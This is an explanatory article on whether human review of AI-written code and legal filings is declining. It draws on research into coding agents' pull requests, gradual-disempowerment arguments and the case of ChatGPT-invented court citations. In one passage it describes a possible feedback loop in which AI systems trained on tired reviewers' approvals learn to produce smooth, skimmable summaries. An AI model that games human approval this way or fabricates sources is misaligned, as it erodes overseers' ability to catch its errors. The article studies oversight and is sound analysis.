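# Declining Human Review of AI-Generated Work in Coding and Law

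## What counts as checking AI output, and why it is predicted to decline

Human review of AI-generated work means that a person examines an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. AI systems now write a growing share of new software, as well as court filings, reports and emails, and they make mistakes in all of these. Most of the safeguards against such mistakes predate these systems. Programmers read one another's changes before accepting them, lawyers answer to the court for what they sign, and office workers read a colleague's memo before acting on it. These practices developed around human authors, who work slowly and often know which parts of their work are unreliable.

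Lawmakers and AI companies rely heavily on the same habits. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor and override high-risk AI systems, and chatbot makers tell users to double-check important answers. But some researchers predict that people will check less as they delegate more, giving AI systems work they would otherwise have done themselves. Testing this prediction takes care because one kind of checking can fall while another holds steady or rises.

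### How code review works

A software project keeps one official copy of its code. A developer who wants to change it edits a separate copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change shown as a list of lines added and removed. Automatic tests usually run at this point. Other members of the project can comment on single lines, ask for changes, or press a button to approve. Someone with the right permission then merges the pull request, which means accepting it into the official copy, and the new code eventually reaches users.

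This procedure does not require a second person to read anything. A project's owners can block merging until someone other than the author approves the change. Many companies do this, but many small or one-person projects do not, so their authors can merge a change seconds after proposing it. Either way, the hosting site (GitHub is the largest) logs who opened the pull request, who commented, who approved and when. Researchers can count these entries across thousands of projects, which is why so much of the evidence on human review comes from code. But the log shows the same approval whether a reviewer read every line and found nothing wrong or read none of them, and a review that two colleagues do together at one desk may not be recorded at all.

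Coding agents have made it less clear who the author is. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes and tests code over many steps, with little or no instruction in between. The person who starts it, the invoker, describes a task, and the agent returns a finished change. The resulting agent-authored pull request may appear under the agent's account or the invoker's. Before the pull request is created, many agents also stop at permission prompts, which are requests for a person's approval before the agent runs a command or deletes a file. An invoker may have clicked "yes" dozens of times by then. Those clicks are also a form of checking, but each covers a single action, and the finished code may still go unread.

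### What a lawyer's signature vouches for

In United States federal civil cases, the nearest equivalent to merging code is signing or filing a paper under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who does so certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the paper's legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Judge P. Kevin Castel set out this duty in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York case about court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer must make the inquiry before signing, and since 1993 the rule has also applied to a lawyer who continues to advocate a contention after filing it.

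A lawyer can get the law wrong, or argue a theory that is unlikely to succeed, without breaching this duty. Castel reasoned that citing a decision that does not exist is different, because a fake opinion is not existing law and gives no honest basis for arguing that existing law should be extended or reversed. State rules of professional conduct impose further duties. New York's forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court or failing to correct one they made earlier.

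Under Rule 11, a lawyer's signature vouches for every citation in a filing, but the rule does not require a second reader, and a reasonable inquiry leaves no public trace. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and prepared the filing without having the full text of any decision the chatbot had supplied. A colleague then submitted it as his own affirmation, and it looked like any other filing. Fabricated citations, which refer to cases, quotations or statutes that do not exist, usually come to light when an opposing lawyer or a judge tries to look them up. Court records therefore show errors that somebody caught, but almost none of the checking that went right. Software projects have the opposite gap, with abundant records of review but few reliable records of the errors that review missed.

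### Four measures of checking

Review coverage is the share of pieces of work with at least one recorded human review. Independent review is review by someone other than the author. Review depth is how closely the reviewer examines the work, which researchers usually have to infer from comments, requested changes or time spent. Review effectiveness is the share of real errors that review catches.

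Suppose a coding agent writes a 400-line change to an online shop's refund calculation, with one error that refunds customers twice when they return part of an order. A colleague of the invoker opens the pull request and approves it ten seconds later. The change counts as covered, and the review was independent because the colleague neither wrote the code nor asked for it. But nobody can read 400 lines in ten seconds, so the review's depth and effectiveness were both close to zero. Now suppose the invoker instead spends forty minutes on the code, finds the double refund, has the agent fix it and merges the result alone. This check was effective, but the log may contain no review, and a researcher counting approvals would classify the change as unreviewed. If the colleague had read the code for forty minutes and still missed the error, the review would have been deep but ineffective.

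A project that reviews fewer changes can still catch more errors in total. Suppose two projects each receive a hundred changes, each containing one error. Reviewers at the first check ninety changes and catch a fifth of the errors in them, or eighteen. Reviewers at the second check only fifty changes but catch three-fifths of the errors in them, or thirty.

People disagree about whether the invoker's own reading counts as independent. If the agent is the author, the invoker is a second reader. But the invoker also chose the task, wants it finished, and may have steered the agent toward the very mistake that needs catching. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) takes the stricter view. One of its recommendations for organisations that use agents is "role separation", under which the person overseeing the output should not also gain from its approval. By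 that standard, much of the present-day checking of agents is self-review or close to it. The strict standard also has a drawback, since the invoker often knows better than anyone what the change was supposed to do.

Depth and effectiveness are harder to measure than coverage, and Mitchell and colleagues propose several indirect signs that they are declining. One is review time that drops while the approval rate stays the same, or that doesn't rise when the work gets more complex. Another is a reviewer who stops asking for more information even when the stakes rise. They also suggest tracking how often people overrule the agent, though this sign is ambiguous by itself because the rate would fall whether reviewers became lax or the agent improved. The most direct test is to plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the reviewer finds them, since ordinary errors are counted only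 if someone eventually notices them. Few workplaces would welcome this test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people who know what is being measured will change how they work to improve their results on those measures.

### The prediction from competition and volume

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the broadest argument that human control will shrink. It describes a gradual loss of control in which no single system has to do anything dramatic, whereas most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI imagined a sudden takeover by a system that had escaped control. Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people can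 steer them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. They argue that AI weakens both kinds of influence when it replaces that labour and thought.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to expect human oversight of AI to decline. The first is that supervising AI takes time and money, so firms that insist on strict human oversight will tend to fall behind competitors that cede more control to their AI systems. Even managers who would prefer to keep supervising will face pressure to stop. The second is that AI labour will become too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to follow, even if they want to. The argument also extends beyond firms, because the economy, culture and politics shape one another, and a loss of influence in one makes it harder to correct a loss in the others. Kulveit and colleagues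 conclude that the process could become effectively irreversible and leave humanity permanently without control over its own future.

The paper is about whole economies, cultures and states. It mentions law only in passing and makes no forecast about pull requests or legal briefs, so a workplace version of its argument has to be derived. Roughly, that version would be that as AI does more of the work, human checking becomes the slowest and most expensive step. Developers and lawyers who check everything deliver later and charge more. Those who check less win the business, the rest copy them, and checking declines. This requires an extra assumption, either that clients cannot easily tell checked work from unchecked work, or that the errors which get through cost too little to cancel the savings. Checking could also decline in this way while civilisation stays under human control, and people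 could lose control of large institutions even if someone still approves every pull request.

Competition and volume would affect review differently. Competition gives people a reason to skip review, so it should reduce coverage first. Volume limits people who still want to review. A developer with two hours a day to read ten changes has twelve minutes for each. If agents raise the number to forty, the developer can spend three minutes on each, or spend twelve minutes on ten of them and let thirty through unread. The choice probably depends on the project's rules. Where every merge requires an approval, coverage will stay near 100 per cent and only depth will fall, which a statistic on coverage alone would not show.

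*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, challenges the competition step. It argues that careless firms will mostly lose out in the market, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Self-driving cars are its main example. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, came out ahead. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, which was notorious for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor list several races to the bottom in American history, including meatpacking, mining, steamboats and fire safety in garment factories, but they argue that these ended once regulation made firms bear the costs of their own carelessness.

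The best reply starts from Narayanan and Kapoor's own explanation of such races, which is that firms cut corners when the harm falls on others and buyers cannot judge safety for themselves. Much software fits that description. A customer cannot see whether anyone read the code, and a flaw may surface years later or hurt someone who never bought the product. A car crash, by contrast, is visible the same day, and a regulator can take away the operator's licence. Court filings are somewhere in between, since an opponent has every reason to look for invented cases and a judge can sanction the lawyer who signed. The objection from market discipline is therefore stronger for law than for most code. Narayanan and Kapoor also grant the part of the prediction that matters most for day-to-day review. If a person must approve every AI decision, they write, the arrangement either "devolves into the human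 acting as a rubber stamp" or loses out to something less safe. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, they expect people to keep control by other means, such as audits, monitoring, and safeguards that halt a system when it crosses a set limit.

Readers of the paper's earlier version raised another doubt in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. One commenter could not see how people would gradually lose power if developers learned to make each AI system do what its designers intend, at little extra cost. A person could always ask the AI where things were heading and act on the answer. Another commenter, who saw merit in both sides, pointed out that people's wishes conflict, and that an AI can faithfully serve a person's wish for comfort now in ways that work against what they would want later. Wishes can conflict in the same way at work. A developer wants correct code but also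 wants to avoid the tedious work of reading it, and a perfectly obedient agent can keep satisfying the second wish.

### Whether overseeing AI wears down the overseer

Competition and volume are outside pressures on reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues, two of them at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society, argue that supervising AI also erodes the abilities that supervision requires. They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation". The more an automatic system can do, the less the human operator practises the task and the less the operator knows about the system's current state. The operator is left with the rare and difficult cases, and so has to step in when practice and awareness are at their lowest.

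Mitchell and colleagues describe coding agents as weakening human review in several ways at once. People who no longer do a task themselves get less practice weighing evidence and solving problems, and beginners may never acquire the skill. People who watch also lose track of the situation faster than people who take part. The large number of approval requests leads to what they call approval fatigue, in which users keep clicking but stop attending to what they approve. Experienced developers fall back on shortcuts, such as treating an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it has passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, so developers have little occasion to find out when they fail.

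Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could reduce checking further. Developers train many AI systems on human feedback and judge them partly by how often users approve of the results. Tired reviewers quickly approve work if the explanation reads smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will give later reviewers even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and they label it "potential" in their figure. AI companies could weaken it by auditing a sample of approvals against an independent measure of quality.

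The evidence for this argument is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite decades of research on older kinds of automation, developers' own accounts of losing concentration, and measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call much of this evidence emerging or initial. It makes the mechanism plausible but does not establish how large the effect is or how quickly it develops. A direct test would count the errors that the same reviewers catch before and after a year of supervising agents.

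Skill loss is also distinct from habituation, which is paying less attention to something after repeatedly encountering it without trouble, though the two can easily occur together. A habituated reviewer could find an error if prompted to look more closely, but a reviewer who has lost the skill, or never had it, could look closely and still miss it. Breaks, rotation and fewer prompts may restore attention, while only regular practice at the underlying work maintains skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both approaches.

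### Three rival accounts

Checking less can be a reasonable response to more reliable work. In trust calibration, people adjust how much they check to how reliable the work has proved to be. Suppose that checking a change takes $20 of a reviewer's time and catches half of all errors, and that each error that gets through costs $1,000. Checking pays as long as more than 4 per cent of changes contain an error. If an agent errs in 10 per cent of changes, review is worth the money, and five errors per hundred changes still get through. If a better agent errs in only 2 per cent, a sensible reviewer stops checking, and two errors per hundred get through. Coverage and effectiveness have both dropped to zero, yet users meet fewer errors than before. Where mistakes are very expensive, a sensible reviewer keeps checking even when errors are rare. If an error costs $100,000, review remains worthwhile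 until errors occur in fewer than one change in 2,500.

People learn a tool's error rate by checking its output, so the less they check, the fewer errors they find and the better the tool's record looks. The American Bar Association's guidance on AI, Formal Opinion 512, says a lawyer may need to verify a tool's results less where prior experience with it "provides a reasonable basis" for relying on them. The state bar of Mississippi has adopted the wording. A critic writing in the National Law Review objects that this is the wrong default for a technology whose main professional danger is plausible falsehood. The objection seems right about casual experience, since a lawyer who has used a tool for months without complaint has learned little about its accuracy unless somebody was looking up the cases. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that people can learn how far to trust agents. They concede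 that people did learn this for search engines, but a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise one step of a plan already under way. The tools also change faster than anyone can learn their faults.

Another possibility is that employers, courts or regulators will tighten the rules after checking has declined for a while and something has gone publicly wrong. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a general case of this kind against gradual disempowerment. He observes that feedback in such scenarios only reinforces the danger, and that societies slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although the history of technology is full of people who organised, resisted and changed course. The criticism is sound, but it gives more reason to expect some correction than help in predicting how much. Jedlička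 offers his historical comparisons as aids to thought, and they do not settle whether a correction would arrive in time or be strong enough. Tighter rules are also likely to raise coverage before they raise depth, because an employer can confirm at a glance that a required approval or signature is there, but requiring attention is much harder.

Machines may also take over the checking. Narayanan and Kapoor point to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, to language models that judge whether a proposed action is safe, and to systems that refer a decision to a person only when the risk or uncertainty is high. AI reviewers, which comment on, approve or block work alongside or instead of a person, are another example. If such checks are good, human coverage could fall steeply while more errors are caught than before. People would instead specify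 what they want and handle the cases that machines refer to them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to look like this. This depends on the checker and the writer having different weaknesses. An AI reviewer with the same blind spots as the coding agent will miss the same mistakes, and a proof that code meets its specification is of little help if nobody noticed that the specification was wrong.

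The accounts differ in what they imply for each measure:

| Account | Review coverage | Review depth | Review effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and volume (derived from Kulveit and colleagues) | Falls, unless a rule compels approval | Falls, most of all where approval is compulsory | Falls |
| Skill loss (Mitchell and colleagues) | No particular change | Falls as attention fades | Falls, even if time spent stays the same |
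| Trust calibration | Falls for reliable tools and low stakes; recovers after errors | Same pattern as coverage | May fall, while fewer errors get through in total |
| Institutions learn | Dips, then rises after visible failures | Rises later and less surely | Rises after a delay |
| Machine checking | Human coverage falls | Falls on routine work, rises on cases referred to people | Falls for human review alone; holds or rises once machine checks count |

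Four of the five accounts allow for a fall in human coverage, at least temporarily, so a fall alone is weak evidence for the pessimistic ones. Stronger evidence would be a decline that is as steep for risky work as for trivial work, with more errors getting through and no recovery after a public failure.

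## How much code AI now writes and submits

The arguments from competition and from volume both depend on people handing more work to AI. The available measures show this happening in software, but they differ widely on how much. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code. A census of public code found an AI system's name on 6.7 per cent of commits in March 2026, even in projects already known to use AI. Google is not a typical software project, but much of the gap is probably due to the two figures counting different things.

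### Four counts of the same work

The oldest measure of AI-written code comes from autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few words or lines as a developer types. Some companies log how often developers accept these suggestions, or how many characters of code come from them. Others estimate the share of lines in merged code that AI wrote. Outside researchers mostly use public records, counting commits (saved steps in a project's history) that name an AI system as author or co-author, or pull requests opened by AI agents.

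The choice matters even within one company. Meta's autocomplete tool CodeCompose had 22 per cent of its suggestions accepted but produced only 8 per cent of the company's code, according to research cited by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*

Suppose a project merges 20 pull requests in a month, adding 10,000 lines of code. Its developers accept 250 of their autocomplete tool's 1,000 suggestions, which add 500 lines. A cloud agent opens four of the pull requests, which add 3,000 lines, and the project squashes each of the four into a single commit under a developer's name when merging it. A second agent runs on the developers' own machines and writes 4,000 lines in 30 commits, signing each as co-author. The developers submit these commits in their own pull requests. People type the other 2,500 lines. After the merges, the month's history contains 100 commits.

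| Count | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 250 of 1,000 | 25% |
| Lines in merged code | 7,500 of 10,000 | 75% |
| Commits naming an AI author | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Pull requests opened by agents | 4 of 20 | 20% |

Robbes and colleagues note that a simple setting switches off the second agent's signature. If the developers use it, the commit figure drops to zero even though the code is the same.

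Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found that commits and pull requests gave very different counts of agents' work across more than 180 million repositories (stores of a project's code and history). They compared their count of commits with AIDev, a large dataset of agent-authored pull requests. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests but only 843 commits, while Anthropic's Claude Code had 850,157 commits but only 5,137 pull requests. The two counts cover somewhat different months, but even when the periods are aligned, the pull-request data missed 79 per cent of the projects where commits revealed Claude Code. Khosravani and Mockus say the counts differ because Codex's work reached projects through squashed pull requests, which erased its name from the history, while Claude Code committed directly and signed its commits.

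What agents appear to do also depends on whether researchers count pull requests or commits. Devin, an agent from Cognition, leaves plenty of both. New features made up 45 per cent of its labelled pull requests but 21 per cent of its labelled commits, while bug fixes made up 27 per cent of the pull requests and 46 per cent of the commits. Most research on human review uses pull requests, so it probably overstates the share of agents' work that is new features and understates the share that is routine repair.

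### What the companies report

Pichai's figure is up from the 25 per cent that Google reported in October 2024 and the 50 per cent it reported by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In April 2026, Google said that 75 per cent of "all new code at Google" was AI-generated and "approved by engineers", according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*.

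The figure covers only new code, not the much larger body of code that Google already had. The statement also gives no unit, and the share could differ depending on whether it is measured in characters, lines or changes. It does not distinguish between an autocomplete line that an engineer accepted and a feature that an agent built alone. "Approved by engineers" is a claim that engineers reviewed the code, with no indication of how thoroughly.

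By the middle of 2026, Meta wanted 65 per cent of its engineers to be using AI for more than 75 per cent of the code they commit. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) describes this as similar to Google's level, but if all engineers commit about the same amount, Meta could reach its target with AI involved in only about half of its code.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how much people leave to the coding agent, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to build it. Each instruction led to around ten actions by the agent, and sometimes more than a hundred. The decision figures measure delegation more directly than any share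 of lines written by AI, because they show who made the choices that a reviewer would later have to check. However, Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its own model classified the decisions by reading transcripts. The analysis also excludes sessions that ran without a person present, where delegation is presumably greatest.

### Traces in public projects

Independent researchers cannot see inside these companies, so they look for traces that agents leave in public code, such as a configuration file, a line in a commit message or a recognisable account name. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by Robbes and colleagues, estimated that 15 to 19 per cent of GitHub projects had used a coding agent in mid-October 2025. The same team searched 128,018 projects in February 2026 and put the range at 22 to 29 per cent. By early April 2026 it was 26 to 33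 per cent.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity "has more than doubled since late 2025". The independent series rose by about three-quarters between October and April. If it kept growing at its February-to-April pace for two more months, both ends of the range would more than double, so the claim is plausible.

Newer projects use coding agents far more than older ones. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in at least 72 per cent of 12,794 projects created after late August 2025. Among projects with agent files, 41 per cent of the new ones had recorded agent involvement in more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 21 per cent of the older ones. Many of the new projects are tools for building or running AI agents, so their developers are unusually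 keen users.

These estimates count a project as an adopter whether an agent wrote one commit or nearly all of them. Khosravani and Mockus come closer to measuring agents' share of the work. In projects with at least one AI-credited commit between December 2025 and April 2026, such commits rose from 1.6 per cent of activity in December to 6.7 per cent in March, excluding ordinary bots. Part of this rise comes from how the projects were selected, since a project that first tried an agent in February has no AI-credited commits in December.

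All of these figures are minimums, and nobody knows how far below the true numbers they are. When Khosravani and Mockus searched for Claude Code only by its account name, they found 28,154 commits, about 3 per cent of what they found by also searching commit messages. Neither method detects agents that leave no trace. The figures can also overstate how much AI wrote, because a person may have done most of the work in a commit that credits an agent as co-author. Some researchers instead train classifiers to recognise AI-written code from its text, for example from how predictable each word is. This could catch unsigned code, but it requires reading every file. Khosravani and Mockus used signatures because they could search for them across the whole collection.

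### How researchers collect agents' pull requests

Two datasets supply much of the evidence on how people review agents' work. One, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), by the same researchers, explains that they found the pull requests by searching GitHub for marks each agent leaves. Codex starts its branch names with "codex/", and Claude Code adds a line crediting Claude as co-author. These marks matter because, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), only Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the person who invoked them.

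Codex accounts for 87 per cent of AIDev, so results from the full dataset mostly reflect one product in its first months. Many studies instead use a smaller, curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the data is old for such a fast-changing field.

*Agents in the Wild* (Mürtz and Müller, 2025) tracks all public pull requests on GitHub and uses rules to decide which ones came from an agent, so its data can give a share as well as a count. In July 2025, its builders estimated in a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News (mnmueller, 2025) that agents accounted for about 7 per cent of all pull requests but only 1 to 2 per cent of those in popular repositories.

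Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) later used this dataset to choose projects for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, a study of review. They kept repositories with at least ten stars and at least one pull request each from an agent and a person between May and November 2025. They drew 3,000 of the 16,317 that qualified, balanced by how active the projects were and how much they used agents. They then downloaded each project's full history up to February 2026, a total of more than 2.5 million pull requests. They labeled a pull request as human unless something marked it as a bot's or an agent's, so the human group includes some unmarked AI work, which will tend to make people and agents look more alike than they are.

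More recent counts are much higher. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, an online tracker, found agent marks on 32.5 per cent of the public pull requests it sampled up to late September 2026. It uses different rules from Mürtz and Müller, and some of the rise since 2025 may come from agents signing their work more often. According to the tracker's notes in Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, some of its larger counts can swing by 30 to 40 per cent between runs, but an error of that size would still leave the share well above 7 per cent. The mix of products has changed too. By late October 2026 the tracker showed more than four times as many marked pull requests from Claude Code as from Codex, though for Codex it detects only those that the cloud service opens.

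### Small teams and single reviewers

In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida and Hou (2026) studied 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025, taken from the curated part of AIDev. They grouped the 2,361 projects by number of contributors. Projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 agent-authored pull requests over the three months, those with six to fifteen averaged 5.6, and larger projects averaged 6.7.

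That lead comes from a handful of small projects that use agents heavily. The median was one or two pull requests in every size group, so a typical small team used agents no more than a typical large one. The averages are also rough, since multiplying them by the number of projects in each group gives about 30,200 pull requests, a fifth more than the sample contains. Large projects are more likely to have somebody who uses an agent. Among the older projects they studied, Robbes and colleagues found agent files in 11 per cent of those with the fewest contributors and 22 per cent of those with the most.

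Raida and Hou found that one person both reviewed and added to the agent's work in 78.9 per cent of pull requests. In another 9.8 per cent, one person reviewed it and changed nothing. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports a formal review on only 24.2 per cent of the pull requests in the curated part of AIDev, so many of Raida and Hou's reviewers must have only commented on the change or dealt with it in some other informal way. Raida and Hou's study does establish that a single person usually handled the agent's work from start to finish.

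Even in small teams with more than 30 agent-authored pull requests, most of these still went through one reviewer, Raida told Help Net Security for *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. This compares projects at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether teams add reviewers as their use grows. Some of the teams had only one member, but large projects mostly relied on one person as well.

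### From a larger share to a longer queue

A rise in the share of code written by AI does not show whether anyone reads that code. Suppose five developers merge 100 changes a month and split the reviewing equally. If AI's share of those changes rises from 25 to 75 per cent and the total stays at 100, each developer still has 20 to review, and may have more time to review them because they write less themselves. If agents instead raise the total to 300, each developer has 60 to review, regardless of the share AI wrote.

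The total seems to be rising steeply. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. The *Show HN* figures imply that the total a year earlier was roughly 400,000 a month. GitHub's number may include private projects, which the earlier one did not, but that is unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference. Many of these pull requests sit in experimental projects with a single owner and don't add to anyone's review queue. Those that do may also take longer to read. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with agents were larger than those by people alone. In a small sample by Khosravani and Mockus, the median commit by the agent OpenHands added 52 lines, against 28 for people working on the same projects.

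Some projects have responded by limiting what reaches their reviewers. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. Zed, which makes a code editor, has turned off pull requests for Delta, a tool in which developers write, review and merge changes while talking with AI agents. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had committed 570 changes to Delta's own code. New samples of pull requests will exclude any project that has turned them off, even if its developers check one another's work carefully.

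## How often AI-written changes are merged without a human reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues studied the histories of 2,860 public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, these projects merged more than half of their agent-written pull requests with no recorded human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12 per cent, close to the rate for changes written by people, which stayed at about 14 per cent. Agents were submitting far more code by the end of the period, so the fall runs against the prediction that people check less as they delegate more.

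Among projects with agent-authored changes, the share that merged all of them without review also fell, from 34 per cent in May 2025 to 13 per cent in February 2026. The median time from opening to merging rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours for agents' changes, and from about five hours to eight for human changes. The longer waits could be due to more careful reading or just longer queues.

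Agarwal and colleagues interpret the trend to mean that people were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked, but later reviewed it much as they review one another's. But each month's figure covers only the projects that merged agents' changes that month, so the set of projects can change. If the early adopters were mostly casual projects and the later ones had stricter review habits, the share of changes merged without review would fall even if no project changed its behaviour. Tracking the same projects over time would separate the two explanations.

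Among projects that merged some work unreviewed, 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests went in without review, compared with 41 per cent of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25 per cent of bug fixes. For human changes, the rate stayed between 8 and 14 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide what to review by perceived risk, as trust calibration would predict. Skipping review of tests is questionable, though, because a faulty test can let later errors through.

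### Why one dataset gives both 14 and 30 per cent

The appendix to the same study gives much higher figures. The average project merged 34.5 per cent of its agent-authored changes and 30.5 per cent of its human ones without human review. The two calculations differ mainly in how they weight projects. The figures of 12 and 14 per cent pool all merged changes, so a project with a thousand changes counts a thousand times as much as a project with one. The averages give every project equal weight.

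Suppose seven teams each merge 100 human-written changes and review all of them, while three people working alone each merge 38 and review none. Altogether, 114 of the 814 changes, or 14 per cent, are merged without review. The average of the ten projects' rates is 30 per cent, because three projects have a rate of 100 per cent. The median rate is zero. Agarwal and colleagues found a median close to zero in every month, for both agents and people.

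The two figures for agents also differ because they cover different periods. The 34.5 per cent average covers the whole period, including the early months when most agent changes were merged without review, while the 12 per cent figure is for the final month. The pooled rate is the better guide to how much unreviewed code enters public projects. The average shows that a sizeable minority of projects do little or no review, whoever writes the code.

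### Whether the invoker counts as a reviewer

All of these figures treat a change as reviewed if any person took part in its review thread, even if that person was the change's own author. For an agent-authored change, the "author" in this sense is the invoker. Agarwal and colleagues also separated the changes by who took part, again averaging across projects:

| People in the review thread | Agent-authored changes | Human-authored changes |
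|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the invoker or author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' changes get more independent review than human ones depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is only a tool and the person who invoked it is the author, someone else took part in 25.4 per cent of agents' changes, compared with 48.0 per cent of human ones. If the agent is the author, the person who invoked it counts as a second reader, and the figure for agents rises to 65.5 per cent.

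The result also depends on which changes are counted. Agarwal and colleagues excluded unreviewed changes and calculated, for each project in each month, the share of agent-authored changes that only the invoker had reviewed. That share was zero in about half of the cases. By this measure, projects that review agents' code at all often involve someone other than the invoker.

Counting the invoker as a human reviewer makes the most sense for simple slips, because programmers easily overlook mistakes in code they have just written, and the invoker did not write this code. It makes less sense for mistakes that came from the invoker's own request.

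Review also spreads knowledge of the code, and the generous definition is misleading for this purpose. Two people know the code after a colleague reviews a human-written change, but only one does if the invoker alone reads an agent's change, just as when nobody reviews a human-written change. The invoker may be good at catching the agent's errors, but does not replace a colleague who could maintain the code later. At least two people were involved in 48.0 per cent of human changes, but the record shows this for at most 25.4 per cent of agents' changes.

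The person who invokes a coding agent often also decides whether to merge its work. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that submitters themselves merged 77.5 per cent of the agents' accepted pull requests, compared with 57.6 per cent of the human-written ones.

The account that opens a pull request can also determine whether a study counts the person who invoked the agent as a reviewer. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) counted merged changes that received no comments or reviews, apart from those by bots or the account that opened the pull request. These made up 1.7 per cent (83 of 4,751) of changes opened under an agent's own account and 79.0 per cent of AI-assisted changes opened under a person's account. Copilot and Devin use their own accounts, so the study treats the people who invoke them as outside reviewers. Codex and Claude Code use the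 invoker's account, so the invoker's comments are ignored. This counting rule probably explains only part of the gap, since the products also encourage different ways of working.

### Comparing changes within the same projects

Gao and colleagues, like several other studies of review coverage, used the curated part of AIDev, a collection of agent-authored pull requests that ends in July 2025. These studies came out in 2026 but describe the early months. Agarwal and colleagues also found that most agents' changes in that period were merged without review.

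Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no review of any kind, by a person or an AI system, on 61.4 per cent of the 33,596 pull requests in this collection. A person took part in only 15.9 per cent. In the repositories for which they also had human-written pull requests, agents' work was slightly more likely than human work to have a review, at 71.1 per cent against 65.5 per cent. The overall figures alone may therefore exaggerate how much people ignored agents' code.

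Those two percentages include reviews in which only an AI system took part. Removing them gives the human share:

| Who reviewed | Agent-authored pull requests | Human-authored pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 552 | 920 |
| People and AI systems | 2,344 | 798 |
| Any person | 2,896 of 9,616 (30.1%) | 1,718 of 5,574 (30.8%) |

In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests in the comparison, people were almost as likely to take part in an agent's change as in a person's. The other 23,980 agent-written pull requests came from repositories with no human-written ones in the comparison, and a person took part in 2,454 of them, or 10.2 per cent. People were about three times as likely to take part in an agent's change in the first group of repositories as in the second. Some projects in the second group may have only one developer and may never have had reviewers,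 so an unreviewed change there does not show that review has declined.

Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed only if it had comments, so an approval without a comment did not count. They counted a person as taking part even if that person only told the agent what to do next. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were such instructions.

Gao and colleagues found the opposite in an overlapping set of repositories. Among merged pull requests from the same projects and dates, only 19.8 per cent of human-written ones had no outside human feedback, compared with 79.0 per cent of AI-assisted ones submitted under people's accounts. The results differ partly because Duma and colleagues counted the invoker's comments, while Gao and colleagues excluded them. Gao and colleagues also counted formal reviews, not only comments, which probably raised the measured rate of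 feedback most for human-written pull requests.

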